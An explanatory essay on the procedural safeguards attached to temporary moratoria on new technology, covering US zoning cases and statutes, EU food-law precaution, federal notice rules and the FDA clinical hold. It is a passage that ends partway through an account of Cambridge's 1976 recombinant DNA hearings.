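# Procedural safeguards for temporary moratoria on new technology, from local zoning law to AI

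## What a temporary moratorium is and why it carries conditions

A temporary moratorium is a legal ban on starting, approving or continuing a defined activity for a limited time while a government studies the activity or writes rules for it. In the United States, moratoria are mainly a tool of land-use law. Towns and counties have long stopped issuing building permits while they rewrote their zoning (the rules on what an owner may build where), and state legislatures and courts have developed procedural rules for these pauses. Local governments now also impose moratoria on the data centers that run artificial intelligence (AI), and lawmakers have proposed them for the development of AI models.

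The New York Department of State's *Land Use Moratoria*, a set of training slides for local officials, defines a moratorium as a local law that suspends landowners' right to obtain development approvals while the community considers changing its plan or regulations. The American Bar Association's *Land Use Moratoria* (2016), a handbook chapter, adds another reason for the suspension, which is to relieve the local government of pressure from applicants who rush to file before stricter rules arrive. Both definitions link the suspension to work the local government has yet to finish, which distinguishes a moratorium from several measures that resemble it or share its name.

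A council that temporarily pauses an activity only has to show that it needs time, whereas a legislature that permanently bans one must defend its conclusion that the activity should not happen. Because the council has less to show, state law often lets it act through a quicker procedure than a permanent rule would need, and places conditions on the pause in exchange.

A moratorium also applies to everyone who carries out an activity. When a regulator suspends one firm's permit, it is responding to that firm's conduct, and competitors can continue. In October 2023, for example, California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless-car permits of a single company, Cruise. Two days later, Cruise voluntarily paused its driverless cars everywhere else. No law required the pause outside California, and the company could have ended it at any time.

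"Moratorium" can also mean a pause on regulating a technology while the technology continues. This causes confusion because it is close to the opposite of the meaning used here. In 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium.

A city can in effect impose a moratorium without declaring one, by delaying applications. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute*, a local government that makes a practice of delaying permits must adopt either a formal moratorium, with all the duties that go with it, or a strategy for its overstretched public facilities. The rule does not apply to permits that the city withholds because they conflict with its existing plan.

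### Why governments pause

A council usually adopts a moratorium because something has come up that its rules do not cover. *Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady, 2023), a guide for North Carolina officials, gives two typical cases: new building has outgrown the water and sewer system, or a high-impact industry wants to move in and the local ordinance does not cover it. The council needs some months to find out what the industry does and to draft rules.

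When a council announces that it is drafting rules, it gives people a reason to hurry to act before the rules take effect. The classic statement of this problem comes from a dispute over a filling station in Alexandria, Virginia. Robert Downham owned an empty lot across from the railroad station, in a neighborhood of houses. The city refused him a permit for a filling station in 1927. He applied again in October 1930 but withdrew the application before the council ruled. In January 1931 the council passed an interim ordinance, a short-lived local law that keeps land use unchanged while officials write permanent rules. Downham sued in February. In July the city adopted full zoning, which put his lot in the most restricted residential class.

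Downham lost *Downham v. City Council of Alexandria*, decided in 1932 by the federal district court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Judge Way reasoned that without some power to act in the interim, any move toward zoning would set off a "race of diligence between property owners", and the finished ordinance would be "like locking the stable after the horse is stolen". Way had no evidence of an actual race. The parties agreed on the facts, the court heard no testimony, and Downham's own plan was already several years old. Way's argument was about incentives, and it has lasted because those incentives are so plain.

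The measure Way upheld was mild. Under the Alexandria City Council's *Ordinance No. 104*, anyone who wanted to build something other than a single dwelling, or to convert a building to business use, first had to submit the application to the zoning commission for review. The council could still approve the application. The ordinance took effect at once and set no end date, stating only that it applied until the city adopted its zoning. The city did so about six months later, so the missing date did no harm, but a slower council could have kept the restrictions in place for years.

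Planning took years at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. The lake was clear because it had few of the nutrients that feed algae, but construction was washing nutrients in, because rain runs off roofs and paving instead of soaking into the ground. In 1980 the two states rewrote the compact, or interstate agreement, under which the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency managed the area. They gave the agency 18 months to set environmental limits and another year to write a plan that met them. Their legislatures also found that building had to stop in the meantime, since it might otherwise use up all the development the region could bear before the plan existed.

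Landowners sued for compensation, and the case produced the leading American decision on moratoria, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Justice Stevens wrote the majority opinion. He argued that if governments had to pay for every pause, officials would hurry their planning or give up moratoria, and owners would then rush to build before the plan was ready. His argument implies that time for study is worth little unless the pause also prevents that rush.

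### What can go wrong

Officials can use a pause for reasons unrelated to study. The New York Department of State warns local governments against using one to slow a project in the hope that the developer will go away, or to halt construction while the community considers buying the land. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a California appeals court in 2019 struck down Huntington Park's pause on new charter schools. The city had cited numerous inquiries from people who wanted to open schools, but the court did not accept that inquiries threatened anyone.

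Courts catch such cases only if they hear them in time. Michigan State University's *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution* repeats an old joke among local officials that a moratorium should always be shorter than the time a lawsuit takes to reach the court's docket. An arbitrary four-month pause may end before any judge reviews it. This is a strong reason to apply some of the safeguards before or just after the vote rather than rely on litigation.

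A moratorium can also drag on through inertia, without any bad faith. After a few months, the Tahoe agency concluded that it could not meet its deadlines, so in August 1981 it stopped most building on sensitive land until the permanent plan was ready. This was an exit condition, which ends a pause when an event occurs rather than on a set date. The agency set its environmental limits about two months late, and when the plan was still not ready in August 1983, it suspended all project reviews for eight more months. It adopted a plan in April 1984, but California sued the same day to block it as too weak, and a court order kept construction frozen until a revised plan arrived in 1987. The trial court found that the agency had worked in good faith and to the best of its ability.

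The justices disagreed about how long this pause had lasted. The majority counted only the agency's own two measures, which totaled 32 months. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, counted almost six years. He held the agency responsible for the court order too, because the plan had failed to meet the agency's own environmental limits. He added that the "permanent" building ban in an earlier case, *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, had lasted less than two years. Whatever one makes of his legal conclusion, the comparison shows that a measure's label is a poor guide to how long it will last. New York courts have struck down pauses of five years in the town of Huntington and seven in the town of Stanford.

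A moratorium also affects people who planned around the old rules. The Tahoe plaintiffs included a class of about 400 owners of vacant lots. They had bought before the 1980 compact took effect, mainly to build retirement or vacation homes, and understood that they could build if they met reasonable requirements. The trial court noted that the average Tahoe lot stood empty for 25 years between purchase and construction, and inferred that the average buyer could not reasonably have expected to build within the six years at issue. That inference may hold for the average buyer, but not for an owner who had finished drawings and a builder waiting in the summer of 1981. The court had no evidence about individual owners with which to identify such cases.

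The burdens also extend beyond landowners. Oregon's legislature noted in the findings that open its moratorium law that one city's pause can upset its neighbors' housing and economic plans. It therefore wanted clear state standards, so that local governments would document the need for a pause and keep its effects small. It also wanted to protect necessary and properly enacted moratoria from "undue litigation". The conditions therefore also protect the moratorium itself, because a council that has followed a known procedure is harder to sue.

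All of these dangers are reasons for more procedure, but procedure takes time, and a moratorium that starts after the rush is useless. Oregon, for example, requires a local government to notify a state department at least 45 days before the final hearing on a moratorium, and any developer who hears of it can file an application in the meantime. Other states have allowed less warning so that governments can act faster. According to the Montana Legislature's *Survey of Western Interim Zoning Statutes* (2009), Colorado counties could adopt temporary regulations for up to six months without a public hearing. No arrangement removes the conflict between speed and care, but a common compromise lets officials impose a short moratorium quickly and requires more procedure to extend it.

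### Who can impose a pause

Two state legislatures, a planning agency and a federal court each stopped construction at Lake Tahoe within a few years of one another, and each relied on a different source of authority. The legislatures of California and Nevada acted by law, through the compact, which barred new subdivisions, condominiums and apartment buildings until the plan was ready or until May 1, 1983, whichever came first. A state legislature can do this under its police power, the general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. Congress has no general police power and must rely on a power listed in the Constitution, such as the power over interstate commerce. The planning agency could pause construction only because the compact gave it authority over land use. The federal court could act only because California had sued, and it froze construction to enforce existing limits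 rather than to allow time to develop new ones.

A local council has no authority of its own. The Michigan Court of Appeals stated in 1970 that the state's townships have no police power except what the state grants them. In many states, though, courts have held that the general power to zone includes the power to pause development. Wyoming's law had no provision for interim zoning in 2009, according to the Montana survey, but its supreme court had accepted an emergency "freeze-resolution" as an implied power of counties. States can also withhold the power. New Jersey, according to the ABA chapter, forbids a local government to stop development in order to prepare a master plan. Voters cannot always impose a moratorium themselves, either. In *Bank of the Orient v. Town of Tiburon* (1990), the California Court of Appeal struck down a temporary construction moratorium that the town's voters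 had adopted by ballot initiative.

Several states have replaced implied power with a statute. Six provisions from five states supply most of the examples in what follows:

- California Government Code 65858, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a city or county quickly prohibit uses that may conflict with a plan or zoning proposal under study.
- The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 35.63.200 Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (1992) governs pauses by cities and towns.
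- The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 36.70.795 Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (1992) applies nearly identical rules to counties.
- The Oregon Legislature's *ORS 197.520 Manner of declaring moratorium* sets out what a local government must do and prove before it stops construction.
- The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*, usually cited as G.S. 160D-107, authorizes pauses on development approvals and gathers most of the known safeguards in a single section.
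- MCL 125.3404, a section of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006), allows interim zoning only while a community prepares its first zoning ordinance.

The Michigan section is therefore much narrower than the others. A Michigan township that already has zoning and wants to pause solar farms must rely on court decisions. New York also relies largely on case law. Its towns use their ordinary powers to pass local laws or amend their zoning, and judges have set the limits case by case. For an emergency pause outside zoning, for example, New York's courts require a municipality to show that it acted from "dire necessity", that the measure is likely to relieve the crisis, and that the municipality is already working on the problem. *An Act to amend the general city law*, a bill in the New York State Legislature, proposed putting temporary moratoria into statute and began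 with the finding that many towns, villages and cities had already enacted them.

### The safeguards and the failures they guard against

| Safeguard | What it involves | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | A statement by the deciding body of the facts and reasons that justify the pause | An arbitrary pause, or one aimed at an unpopular applicant |
| Notice and a public hearing | A chance for affected people to speak, before the vote or soon after it | A decision in ignorance of its effects |
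| Provisional order | An emergency order that takes effect before a full hearing and expires quickly | A pause that comes after the rush |
| End date with lapse by default | The pause ends on its date unless someone acts to renew it | A ban through inertia |
| Work plan | A published schedule of the studies and drafting | A pause in which nobody does the work |
| Conditions on renewal | A new decision, with its own requirements, to go past the end date | Extension out of habit |
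| Protection of vested rights | A legal right to finish certain projects under the earlier rules | Losses for people who relied on those rules |
| Hardship exemption | Permission for one party to proceed because its burden is exceptional | A general rule that ruins a particular person |
| Court review | A judge's power to halt an unlawful pause | Officials who ignore the other safeguards |

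## Written findings: the reasons that must be given

Findings are the stated facts and reasons for a local moratorium. Planning staff or the city attorney usually draft them, and the council adopts them as part of the ordinance. The evidence comes from staff reports, engineering studies and testimony at hearings. Once the council has named a specific problem, a judge can check whether the evidence shows that the problem exists and whether the moratorium would help address it.

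A New Jersey judge reviewed a development moratorium in Middletown. The state allows a moratorium only if a qualified health professional gives a written opinion that there is "a clear imminent danger to the health of the inhabitants", so the township cannot make that finding itself. In the summer of 1988 some residents had low water pressure, and in October the township stopped considering large developments for six months. The county health officer supported the pause with a letter warning that the reservoirs held only about seven weeks of raw water.

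Judge Peskoe (1989), in *NJ Shore Builders v. Mayor*, found that the facts did not support the township's moratorium. Water company witnesses had explained that the reservoirs refilled naturally and that treatment and pumping limited the supply. The company could pump 56 million gallons a day for short periods, against a summer peak of 50 million, and it expected to add another 10 million by May 1989. The moratorium was also poorly suited to the danger, because large developments still at the planning stage would use hardly any water within six months, and small developments were not covered. Peskoe struck the ordinance down, holding that a moratorium needs "clear and specific factual support", which is more than courts usually require for zoning decisions.

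### What the state laws require

California's section, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a city temporarily ban only uses that may conflict with a plan or zoning proposal it is studying or intends to study within a reasonable time. The ordinance must contain findings that there is "a current and immediate threat to the public health, safety ..." and that approving more permits or other entitlements (official permissions to use land in a certain way) would result in that threat. A city with dangerous traffic therefore has to explain how the permits it wants to stop would add to the danger. The city does not have to consider alternatives before it first adopts a pause, but it does when it extends one that blocks apartment buildings.

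The North Carolina General Assembly's *Moratoria* section names no particular danger. The ordinance must instead include four statements when the council adopts it:

1. The problems or conditions that make the pause necessary, the alternatives the local government considered, and why it judged them inadequate.
2. The approvals that the pause covers, and how stopping them will address the problem.
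3. The end date, and why the pause reasonably needs to last that long.
4. The actions the local government will take during the pause, with a schedule.

The first statement limits the rest, because the pause may last no longer than the government needs to resolve the conditions it describes. The section sets no minimum for how serious those conditions must be, so a council with a modest problem can comply if it has a good schedule for resolving it. A council may not, however, use a moratorium to write new rules for housing.

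Oregon's statute, in Public.Law's *Manner of declaring moratorium*, gives a local government two ways to justify a moratorium. One, for urban land, is to show that a pause would prevent a shortage of public facilities. The government must estimate by how much new development would exceed capacity, identify any facilities that are over capacity, and state how much capacity it has already committed. The pause may cover only the areas that would have a shortage, and the government must have accommodated housing and economic needs as far as possible when allocating the remaining capacity.

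The other route is to show a "compelling need". For urban land, this takes five findings:

- Existing law cannot prevent "irrevocable public harm" from development.
- The pause will not unreasonably restrict the supply of housing, commercial buildings or industrial buildings.
- Other methods are unsatisfactory, for stated reasons.
- The harm outweighs the effects on neighboring governments.
- The local government has the resources to finish its new rules before the pause ends.

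For rural land, the government needs no finding about its neighbors, but it must have a work plan and a time schedule. On both routes it can rely on "reasonably available information", so a council can pause a new technology while it completes its research.

These laws differ in whether the council must show a danger, a plan for using the time, or both. The Idaho Legislature's *Interim ordinances and moratoriums* lets a county adopt an interim ordinance because it is preparing a plan, but the county must also find "imminent peril" to stop issuing permits. According to the law firm Archer Law, New Jersey used to allow interim zoning for a year while a town prepared a new master plan, but in 1985 the legislature replaced that ground with danger to health.

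| Law | Danger or problem to show | Planning to show |
|---|---|---|
| California | A current and immediate threat that new approvals would cause | A plan or zoning proposal that the city is studying or intends to study |
| North Carolina | A problem or condition, with no minimum seriousness | A schedule of actions |
| Oregon, shortage route | A shortage of public facilities during the pause | Not among the required findings |
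| Oregon, compelling need | Irrevocable public harm | Enough resources to finish the rules (urban) or a work plan (rural) |
| Idaho, interim ordinance | None | A plan or amendment in preparation |
| Idaho, moratorium on permits | Imminent peril | A plan or amendment in preparation |
| New Jersey | A clear imminent danger to health | None, and planning alone is not a permitted reason |

### Inquiries about charter schools

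In practice, California's test has depended on the timing of a danger, though it sounds as if it concerns the danger's size. Huntington Park lost its moratorium on new charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, because of timing.

Huntington Park, a city of 3.1 square miles in Los Angeles County, had about 59,000 people and 20 schools, six of them charter schools. One neighborhood had three schools within a block, and the police met school representatives every month to discuss the traffic. The city also wanted to keep some of its scarce land for businesses that bring in revenue. A new charter school needed a permit that the city could refuse, but the zoning code had no development standards for such schools.

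In September 2016 the council adopted a 45-day pause and declared a current and immediate threat. It cited "numerous inquiries and requests" for new schools, harm that existing charter schools had done in some places, and gaps in its code. The city planner reported "at least five inquiries" and several serious discussions in the previous year. The record contained no permit applications. In October the council extended the pause by 10 months and 15 days, again citing the inquiries.

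The California Charter Schools Association sued and lost in the trial court, but the California Court of Appeal ruled in its favor in *Cal. Charter Schools Assn. v. City of Huntington Park* (2019). The court accepted the city's facts as true but held that, as a matter of law, inquiries, requests and meetings could not amount to a current and immediate threat. It reasoned that a school that asks about a site has no right to open there, and that if the school applies, the city can still refuse the permit or attach conditions. The school gains a vested right only after the city grants the permit and the school acts on it to its detriment. An earlier court had held that even a filed application posed no immediate threat, so an inquiry could hardly pose one.

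In that earlier case, San Juan Capistrano temporarily stopped processing applications in 1998 after a developer proposed 356 homes. The city's finding closely followed the wording of the statute. When the developer questioned it, the city explained that processing applications while the general plan might change would waste money and staff time. Presiding Justice Sills (1999), in *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court*, held that a city could use an interim ordinance only where approval of a project was imminent.

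Sutter County met that test with a much vaguer account of the harm. Its outgoing board of supervisors had approved 19 development agreements, which lock in the land-use rules in force when the parties sign them. The agreements would have allowed four new towns with 140,000 people in a county of about 65,000. A new board took office on January 4, 1993, before a planned referendum on the towns. The first agreements were due to take effect on January 7. On January 6 the new board adopted an urgency ordinance, finding that the agreements could radically change the county's way of life before residents had voted and could restrict the board's power to regulate.

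Justice Davis (1997), in *216 Sutter Bay Associates v. County of Sutter*, upheld the finding. The towns had not been built and the board offered no measurement of the damage they would do, but the developers were days away from gaining rights that a later vote could not easily undo. Davis added that courts will not examine the truth of the facts in such an ordinance if those facts could reasonably amount to an urgency. Sutter County won with a prediction of harm and a deadline, even though Huntington Park lost with documented traffic problems. California's courts have been strict about whether a project's approval is imminent and fairly lenient about proof of the harm.

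### Shelters in Norwalk

Norwalk, also in Los Angeles County, put little in its findings when it paused approvals of homeless shelters, supportive housing, car washes, laundromats, payday lenders and liquor stores in August 2024. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *People of the State of California v. City of Norwalk et al* (2025) summarizes the state's complaint against the pause. The council cited an "unprecedented demand" for supportive housing, declared that shelters and such housing had a detrimental impact on the city, and found an immediate threat. It also wrote that it needed time to study these land uses and determine their "potential adverse impacts". It is hard to see how the council could know that the impacts were an immediate threat before it had determined what they were.

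In September the council extended the pause with essentially the same findings. By then staff had looked at business licenses, the rules in nearby cities, published articles and calls for public safety services. The state alleged that none of this showed a threat and sued in November.

Norwalk argued that the case was moot because it had suspended enforcement in October. The judge disagreed because the city could start enforcing again. In February 2025 he let the case proceed without deciding whether the findings were adequate, and no court ever decided that question. *Governor Newsom announces Norwalk to overturn illegal homeless shelter ban* (California Governor's Office, 2025) reported a settlement in September, under which the city would repeal the ban, pay $250,000 into a housing fund and accept state monitoring. *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (California Attorney General), the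 proposed text of the settlement, also requires Norwalk to make factual findings, with analysis, whenever it rejects shelters or affordable housing until its current housing plan ends in 2029.

Norwalk officials defended the pause to the end, telling HeySoCal in *Norwalk, state agree on repealing homeless shelter ban* that it had let them "insist on collaboration with Los Angeles County" and build in safety measures from the start. Those may have been real benefits, but gaining bargaining power does not show that there was a threat to health, safety or welfare.

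The state had warned cities about weakly supported findings before Norwalk acted. In guidance on urgency ordinances, the California Attorney General (2023) advised that neither uncertainty about how a new housing law would work nor general concerns about appearance could justify one. The Attorney General also rejected such ordinances where a city could deal with the danger by refusing individual permits. The guidance is the state's reading of the law and does not bind the courts, but a council can use it to tell what the state is likely to argue.

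### When the harm has not happened yet

The imminence rule makes a pause on a new industry vulnerable to a lawsuit if a council adopts it before any approval is imminent. In the autumn of 2026, several California cities used the same section to pause data centers. South El Monte had none in development, according to Streetsblog Los Angeles' *South El Monte Puts 45 Day Moratorium on Data Center and Battery* (2026), and a speaker for steel and construction groups objected that the statute required a current and immediate harm. In KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026), Councilwoman Cheylynda Barnard called her city's pause "preemptive" and argued that the time to act was before a developer showed up. Under *Huntington Park*, that is too early. San Francisco's supervisors declared an immediate threat in the absence of comprehensive rules,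 as KTVU's *SF approves 45-day data center moratorium* reported, but gaps in the code were not enough to justify Huntington Park's ordinance.

A precautionary standard would be easier to meet because it lets a government act on evidence that serious harm is possible, even if scientists cannot yet establish how likely it is. European Union food law contains both standards, and a dispute over genetically modified maize showed how they relate.

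The European Commission had authorized the maize, MON 810, in 1998, after a scientific committee found no reason to expect harm. In April 2013 Italy sent the Commission new studies and asked for an emergency ban. The Commission saw no urgent need, but Italy banned cultivation anyway that July, for up to 18 months. In September the EU's food safety authority reported that Italy's documents contained no new scientific evidence to justify the ban. Italian prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato and two others with growing the maize, and an Italian court asked the EU's highest court whether the ban had been lawful.

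The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fidenato and Others* (2017) sets out the two relevant rules. The general food law allows provisional measures where an assessment has identified possible harm to health "but scientific uncertainty persists". The measures must be proportionate, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time. The rule on emergency measures against authorized genetically modified products is stricter and requires it to be "evident" that a product is likely to constitute a serious risk. The court held that precaution was "not sufficient" for these emergency measures, as quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The stricter rule is easier to defend for a product like the genetically modified maize in this case, which had already passed a safety assessment, than for a technology that nobody has assessed.

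A government that invokes precaution must still produce evidence. In *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 30 March 2017*, Michal Bobek, who advised the court, wrote that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough and that the authorities must identify the possible harm and assess it with the most reliable data available (Bobek, 2017). Once the uncertainty disappears, the justification for the measure normally disappears too. He also worried that a broad version of the precautionary principle could become "a universal incantation to block innovation", since anything new goes beyond what people already know.

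That worry supports the current-threat standard, but a better argument is that a council with no approval near doesn't need the quicker procedure, because it has time to write permanent rules in the ordinary way. South El Monte had no project before it and could have begun drafting at once. The standard also lets a court check the date and status of an application rather than assess a claim of "possible harm", which can describe almost anything.

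The best argument for precaution is that evidence about a new technology often comes from the study that the pause is meant to allow. If a government must prove the danger first, it can pause only after the harm has started, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. The current-threat standard also works only if officials know that an approval is coming. In Gilroy, California, the community development director approved an Amazon data center in 2025, and neither the planning commission nor the council had to review it, according to the Gilroy Dispatch's *Gilroy City Council adopts moratorium on new data centers*. Many new technologies need no approval. A company in the United States generally needs no permit to train an AI model, so a rule that requires an imminent permit would not apply.

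The Sutter County case suggests a way to combine the two. In its finding, the county was uncertain about the harm but gave the exact date after which it would lose its power to prevent it. Where no permit exists, a government could identify another event that later rules could not reverse, such as the public release of a product that its maker cannot recall. It would still have to show, as Bobek required, that the possible harm is more than speculative.

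### A weak finding and an adequate one

Suppose a company invents a way to store a neighborhood's electricity as hydrogen in tanks under parking lots. A town council wants to pause these stores while it writes rules. It might adopt this finding:

> The town has received many inquiries about buried hydrogen stores. These facilities may harm residents, and the zoning code has no standards for them. The council therefore finds a current and immediate threat to public health, safety and welfare.

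Or it might adopt this one:

> A company has filed a complete application to store gas 30 feet from an apartment building. Staff must decide it by June 10, and the code does not let them refuse it or require a greater distance. At the company's test site, 3 of 40 tanks leaked in their first year. The fire marshal advises that a leak the size of those could ignite in a basement. Nobody has measured how the gas moves through the town's clay soil. The council considered adding safety conditions to this permit, but the code does not allow them. It asked the company to wait, and the company declined. The pause covers gas storage within 200 feet of a home. It will last five months: three for soil tests, which the town has funded, and two for drafting and hearings.

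The first finding has the same faults as Huntington Park's. It would fit any unfamiliar business, and the company could not disprove it, since it contains almost no facts. It also gives no guidance on how long the pause should last or which stores it should cover.

In the second, the company can challenge the leak rate or produce its own soil data. The council still needs to explain why it chose 200 feet as the limit, because a careful judge might ask. But the June deadline meets California's imminence requirement, and the alternatives and the schedule cover most of North Carolina's requirements. Oregon would require more on the effects outside the town, and New Jersey would require a health professional's opinion instead of the fire marshal's.

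If the company withdrew its application the day before the vote, the tanks would leak as often as before and the soil would be just as poorly understood, so a precautionary standard would still permit the pause. But in California, the council would have lost its best evidence of a current and immediate threat.

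## Notice, hearings and voting rules

Advance notice of a moratorium can set off the rush to file applications that it is meant to prevent. A council that votes without notice avoids the rush, but it votes knowing little about the plans of the people it binds, and they learn of the pause only after it has started. State legislatures have responded by moving the hearing to after the vote, requiring a larger majority, or adjusting the notice to the urgency and length of the pause.

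### A hearing within 60 days

Washington lets a city council adopt a moratorium before holding a hearing. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (1992), the council must then hold one within 60 days and, if it has not already adopted findings that justify the moratorium, do so immediately after the hearing. A landowner may therefore be subject to a moratorium for two months before the council justifies it. Snoqualmie's 2026 ordinance, which MRSC's *Development Regulations and Zoning* offers as a sample for other local governments, stopped new battery storage facilities for a year and called for a hearing within 60 days.

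The Washington State Legislature's *Synopsis as Enacted* (1992) lists several purposes of a moratorium, including avoiding "a rush of development" before stricter rules. According to the legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 5727* (1992), supporters of the bill testified that some local governments had abused their power to impose moratoria. Opponents of the original bill replied that nobody had given an example. They also said local governments needed moratoria because of the state's vesting rule, which lets a developer lock in the current rules by filing a complete application.

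An earlier, stricter version of the bill gave local governments 30 days to hold the hearing and adopt findings, and it voided any emergency moratorium that broke the rules, according to a Washington State Legislature summary. The enacted section allows 60 days and has no clause on what happens if a council misses the deadline. The House passed the bill 96 to 0.

Snohomish County exempts moratoria and interim zoning from the public hearing it requires before its council adopts other kinds of emergency land-use measures. Advance warning would do the most damage in the exempted cases.

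### Four votes out of five

California's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a council adopt a 45-day moratorium without the usual zoning procedure if four-fifths of its members agree. To extend it, the council must publish notice, hold a hearing and pass the extension by another four-fifths vote. People who attend the hearing can therefore try to influence that vote, whereas a Washington council that has already adopted findings can hold its hearing and leave the moratorium in place without voting again.

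A California city can also give notice and hold a hearing before it adopts a moratorium. The moratorium still needs a four-fifths vote and still lasts only 45 days at first, but the city can then extend it once for a long period instead of twice for shorter ones. Either way, the moratorium can last two years in total. Early notice therefore spares the city one later hearing but gives developers time to act before the moratorium starts, so a city that fears a rush seems to have little reason to choose this route.

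Huntington Park's pause on charter schools and Norwalk's pause on homeless shelters both needed a four-fifths vote to pass. Under that rule, two members of a five-member council can block a pause. This stops a bare majority from using the fast procedure, but it does much less to protect an applicant whom nearly the whole council opposes, because a council can be united without having evidence of a threat.

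### Notice that depends on urgency and length

North Carolina requires more warning for longer pauses. David Owens, in material adapted from his *Land Use Law in North Carolina* (2023), sets out the state's requirements:

| Type of pause | Hearing before the vote | Published notice |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to public health and safety | Not required | Not required |
| 60 days or less | Required | Once, at least 7 days before |
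| More than 60 days, counting extensions | Required | Twice, in separate calendar weeks, with the first notice 10 to 25 days before |

A council can adopt a 60-day pause on a week's notice, then use the 60 days to advertise and hold the fuller hearing required for a longer pause. However, the week's notice still gives developers who have their paperwork ready enough time to file applications before the first pause begins.

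The City of Durham's code removes even that week. The council first passes a resolution, with findings, that calls for a public hearing on a moratorium. The city can then immediately stop accepting, reviewing and approving applications the moratorium would cover. The public still gets notice, but applicants no longer gain anything by rushing to file. The drawback is that the council stops applicants before any of them have spoken. This drawback is small if the hearing follows within a few weeks, but it would grow if the council kept postponing the hearing.

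Durham can act without the resolution or any notice if there is an "imminent and substantial threat", but it must still hold a public hearing. The people most likely to attend an unadvertised hearing are those who already follow every meeting, such as lobbyists and regular critics of the council.

### Federal rules and emergency orders

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and explains its final version, which usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication. An agency can skip the notice and comments for "good cause", meaning that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", but it has to give its reasons in the rule.

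The risk that advance notice will set off a rush can be good cause for skipping it. In *DeRieux v. Five Smiths* (1974), a dispute over football ticket prices during the national price freeze of 1971, a federal appeals court accepted that advance notice would have led sellers to raise their prices before the freeze began. But courts generally read the exception narrowly, and they are less receptive when an agency has known about a problem for months and is short of time because of its own delay. Agencies that rely on good cause often invite comments after the rule takes effect, much as Washington's councils hold their hearings after the vote, but the Act sets no deadline for responding to those comments.

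A landowner under a general moratorium usually has only the hearing that state law provides. The Constitution's due process clauses generally require notice and a hearing when the government acts against particular people. But in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that a measure covering a large number of people does not require a hearing for each of them. Owens cites two federal appeals courts that rejected due process challenges, one to a six-month moratorium that affected an adult business and the other to a 31-month moratorium on docks and piers.

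For an order against one named party, by contrast, the Court has allowed the government to act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a harness-racing trainer whom New York suspended for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because the law did not ensure a prompt hearing afterward. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he was at fault.

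How soon an agency must hold a hearing depends on the interests at stake and the risk of a mistake. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that a suspended bank president might wait up to 90 days for a decision. A grand jury had already indicted him, so the suspension did not rest on the agency's judgment alone. Some agencies cannot order suspensions themselves and must ask a court.

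### The FDA's clinical hold

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, can provisionally stop a drug trial by issuing a clinical hold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines this as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that has begun. A hold binds only one company, so it is not a moratorium, but its deadlines are more exact than those in most moratorium laws. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reported that the agency issues hundreds of hold letters a year.

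Suppose a company wants to test a new drug on people:

1. On March 1, the FDA receives the company's application. If the agency does nothing, the trial can start on March 31.
2. On March 29, after reviewers have decided that the first dose is too high and have failed to settle the matter with the company, the FDA imposes a hold by telephone and briefly explains why. If patients faced an immediate and serious risk, it could skip the discussion.
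3. By April 28, the head of the responsible FDA division must send the company a written explanation.
4. On June 1, the company asks in writing to proceed and sends a complete response to the FDA's objections.
5. By July 1, the FDA must answer in writing, lifting the hold or keeping it, and give its reasons.

If the FDA misses the first deadline, the trial can begin, but if it misses the last one, the hold stays in place until the agency tells the company otherwise. The company can complain about the delay but cannot give anyone the drug. When a hold interrupts a running trial, the company may not enroll new patients and must take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

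In 1997, Congress added the deadline for the FDA's answer. When the FDA amended the rule, it explained that the deadline runs only from the day it receives a complete response to the issues in the hold order, so the period does not begin if a company leaves a question unanswered. The division that imposed the hold also decides whether the response is good enough, although the company can ask for reconsideration.

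The written exchange replaces a hearing. This works because the FDA has expert staff and the company knows its own drug, so they can argue about a dose or a toxicity test on paper. A moratorium on a whole technology affects many more people, some of whom do not know what to ask.

### The Cambridge pause on recombinant DNA

In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on recombinant DNA, a technology that most of its members had barely heard of. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. Biologists had voluntarily put off some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 because they feared creating dangerous organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss safety. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, then wrote guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1,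 with the least containment, to P4, with the most.

In February 1976, as part of Cambridge's permitting process for a P3 laboratory it wanted to build, Harvard announced a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that the notice described a plan to "renovate" space for research on cells, tumors, viruses and plasmids (small loops of DNA) without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. Although Harvard had given notice, most of Cambridge still did not know what it planned. The dispute became public only after some of Harvard's own biologists objected and another newspaper put the laboratory on its cover in June.

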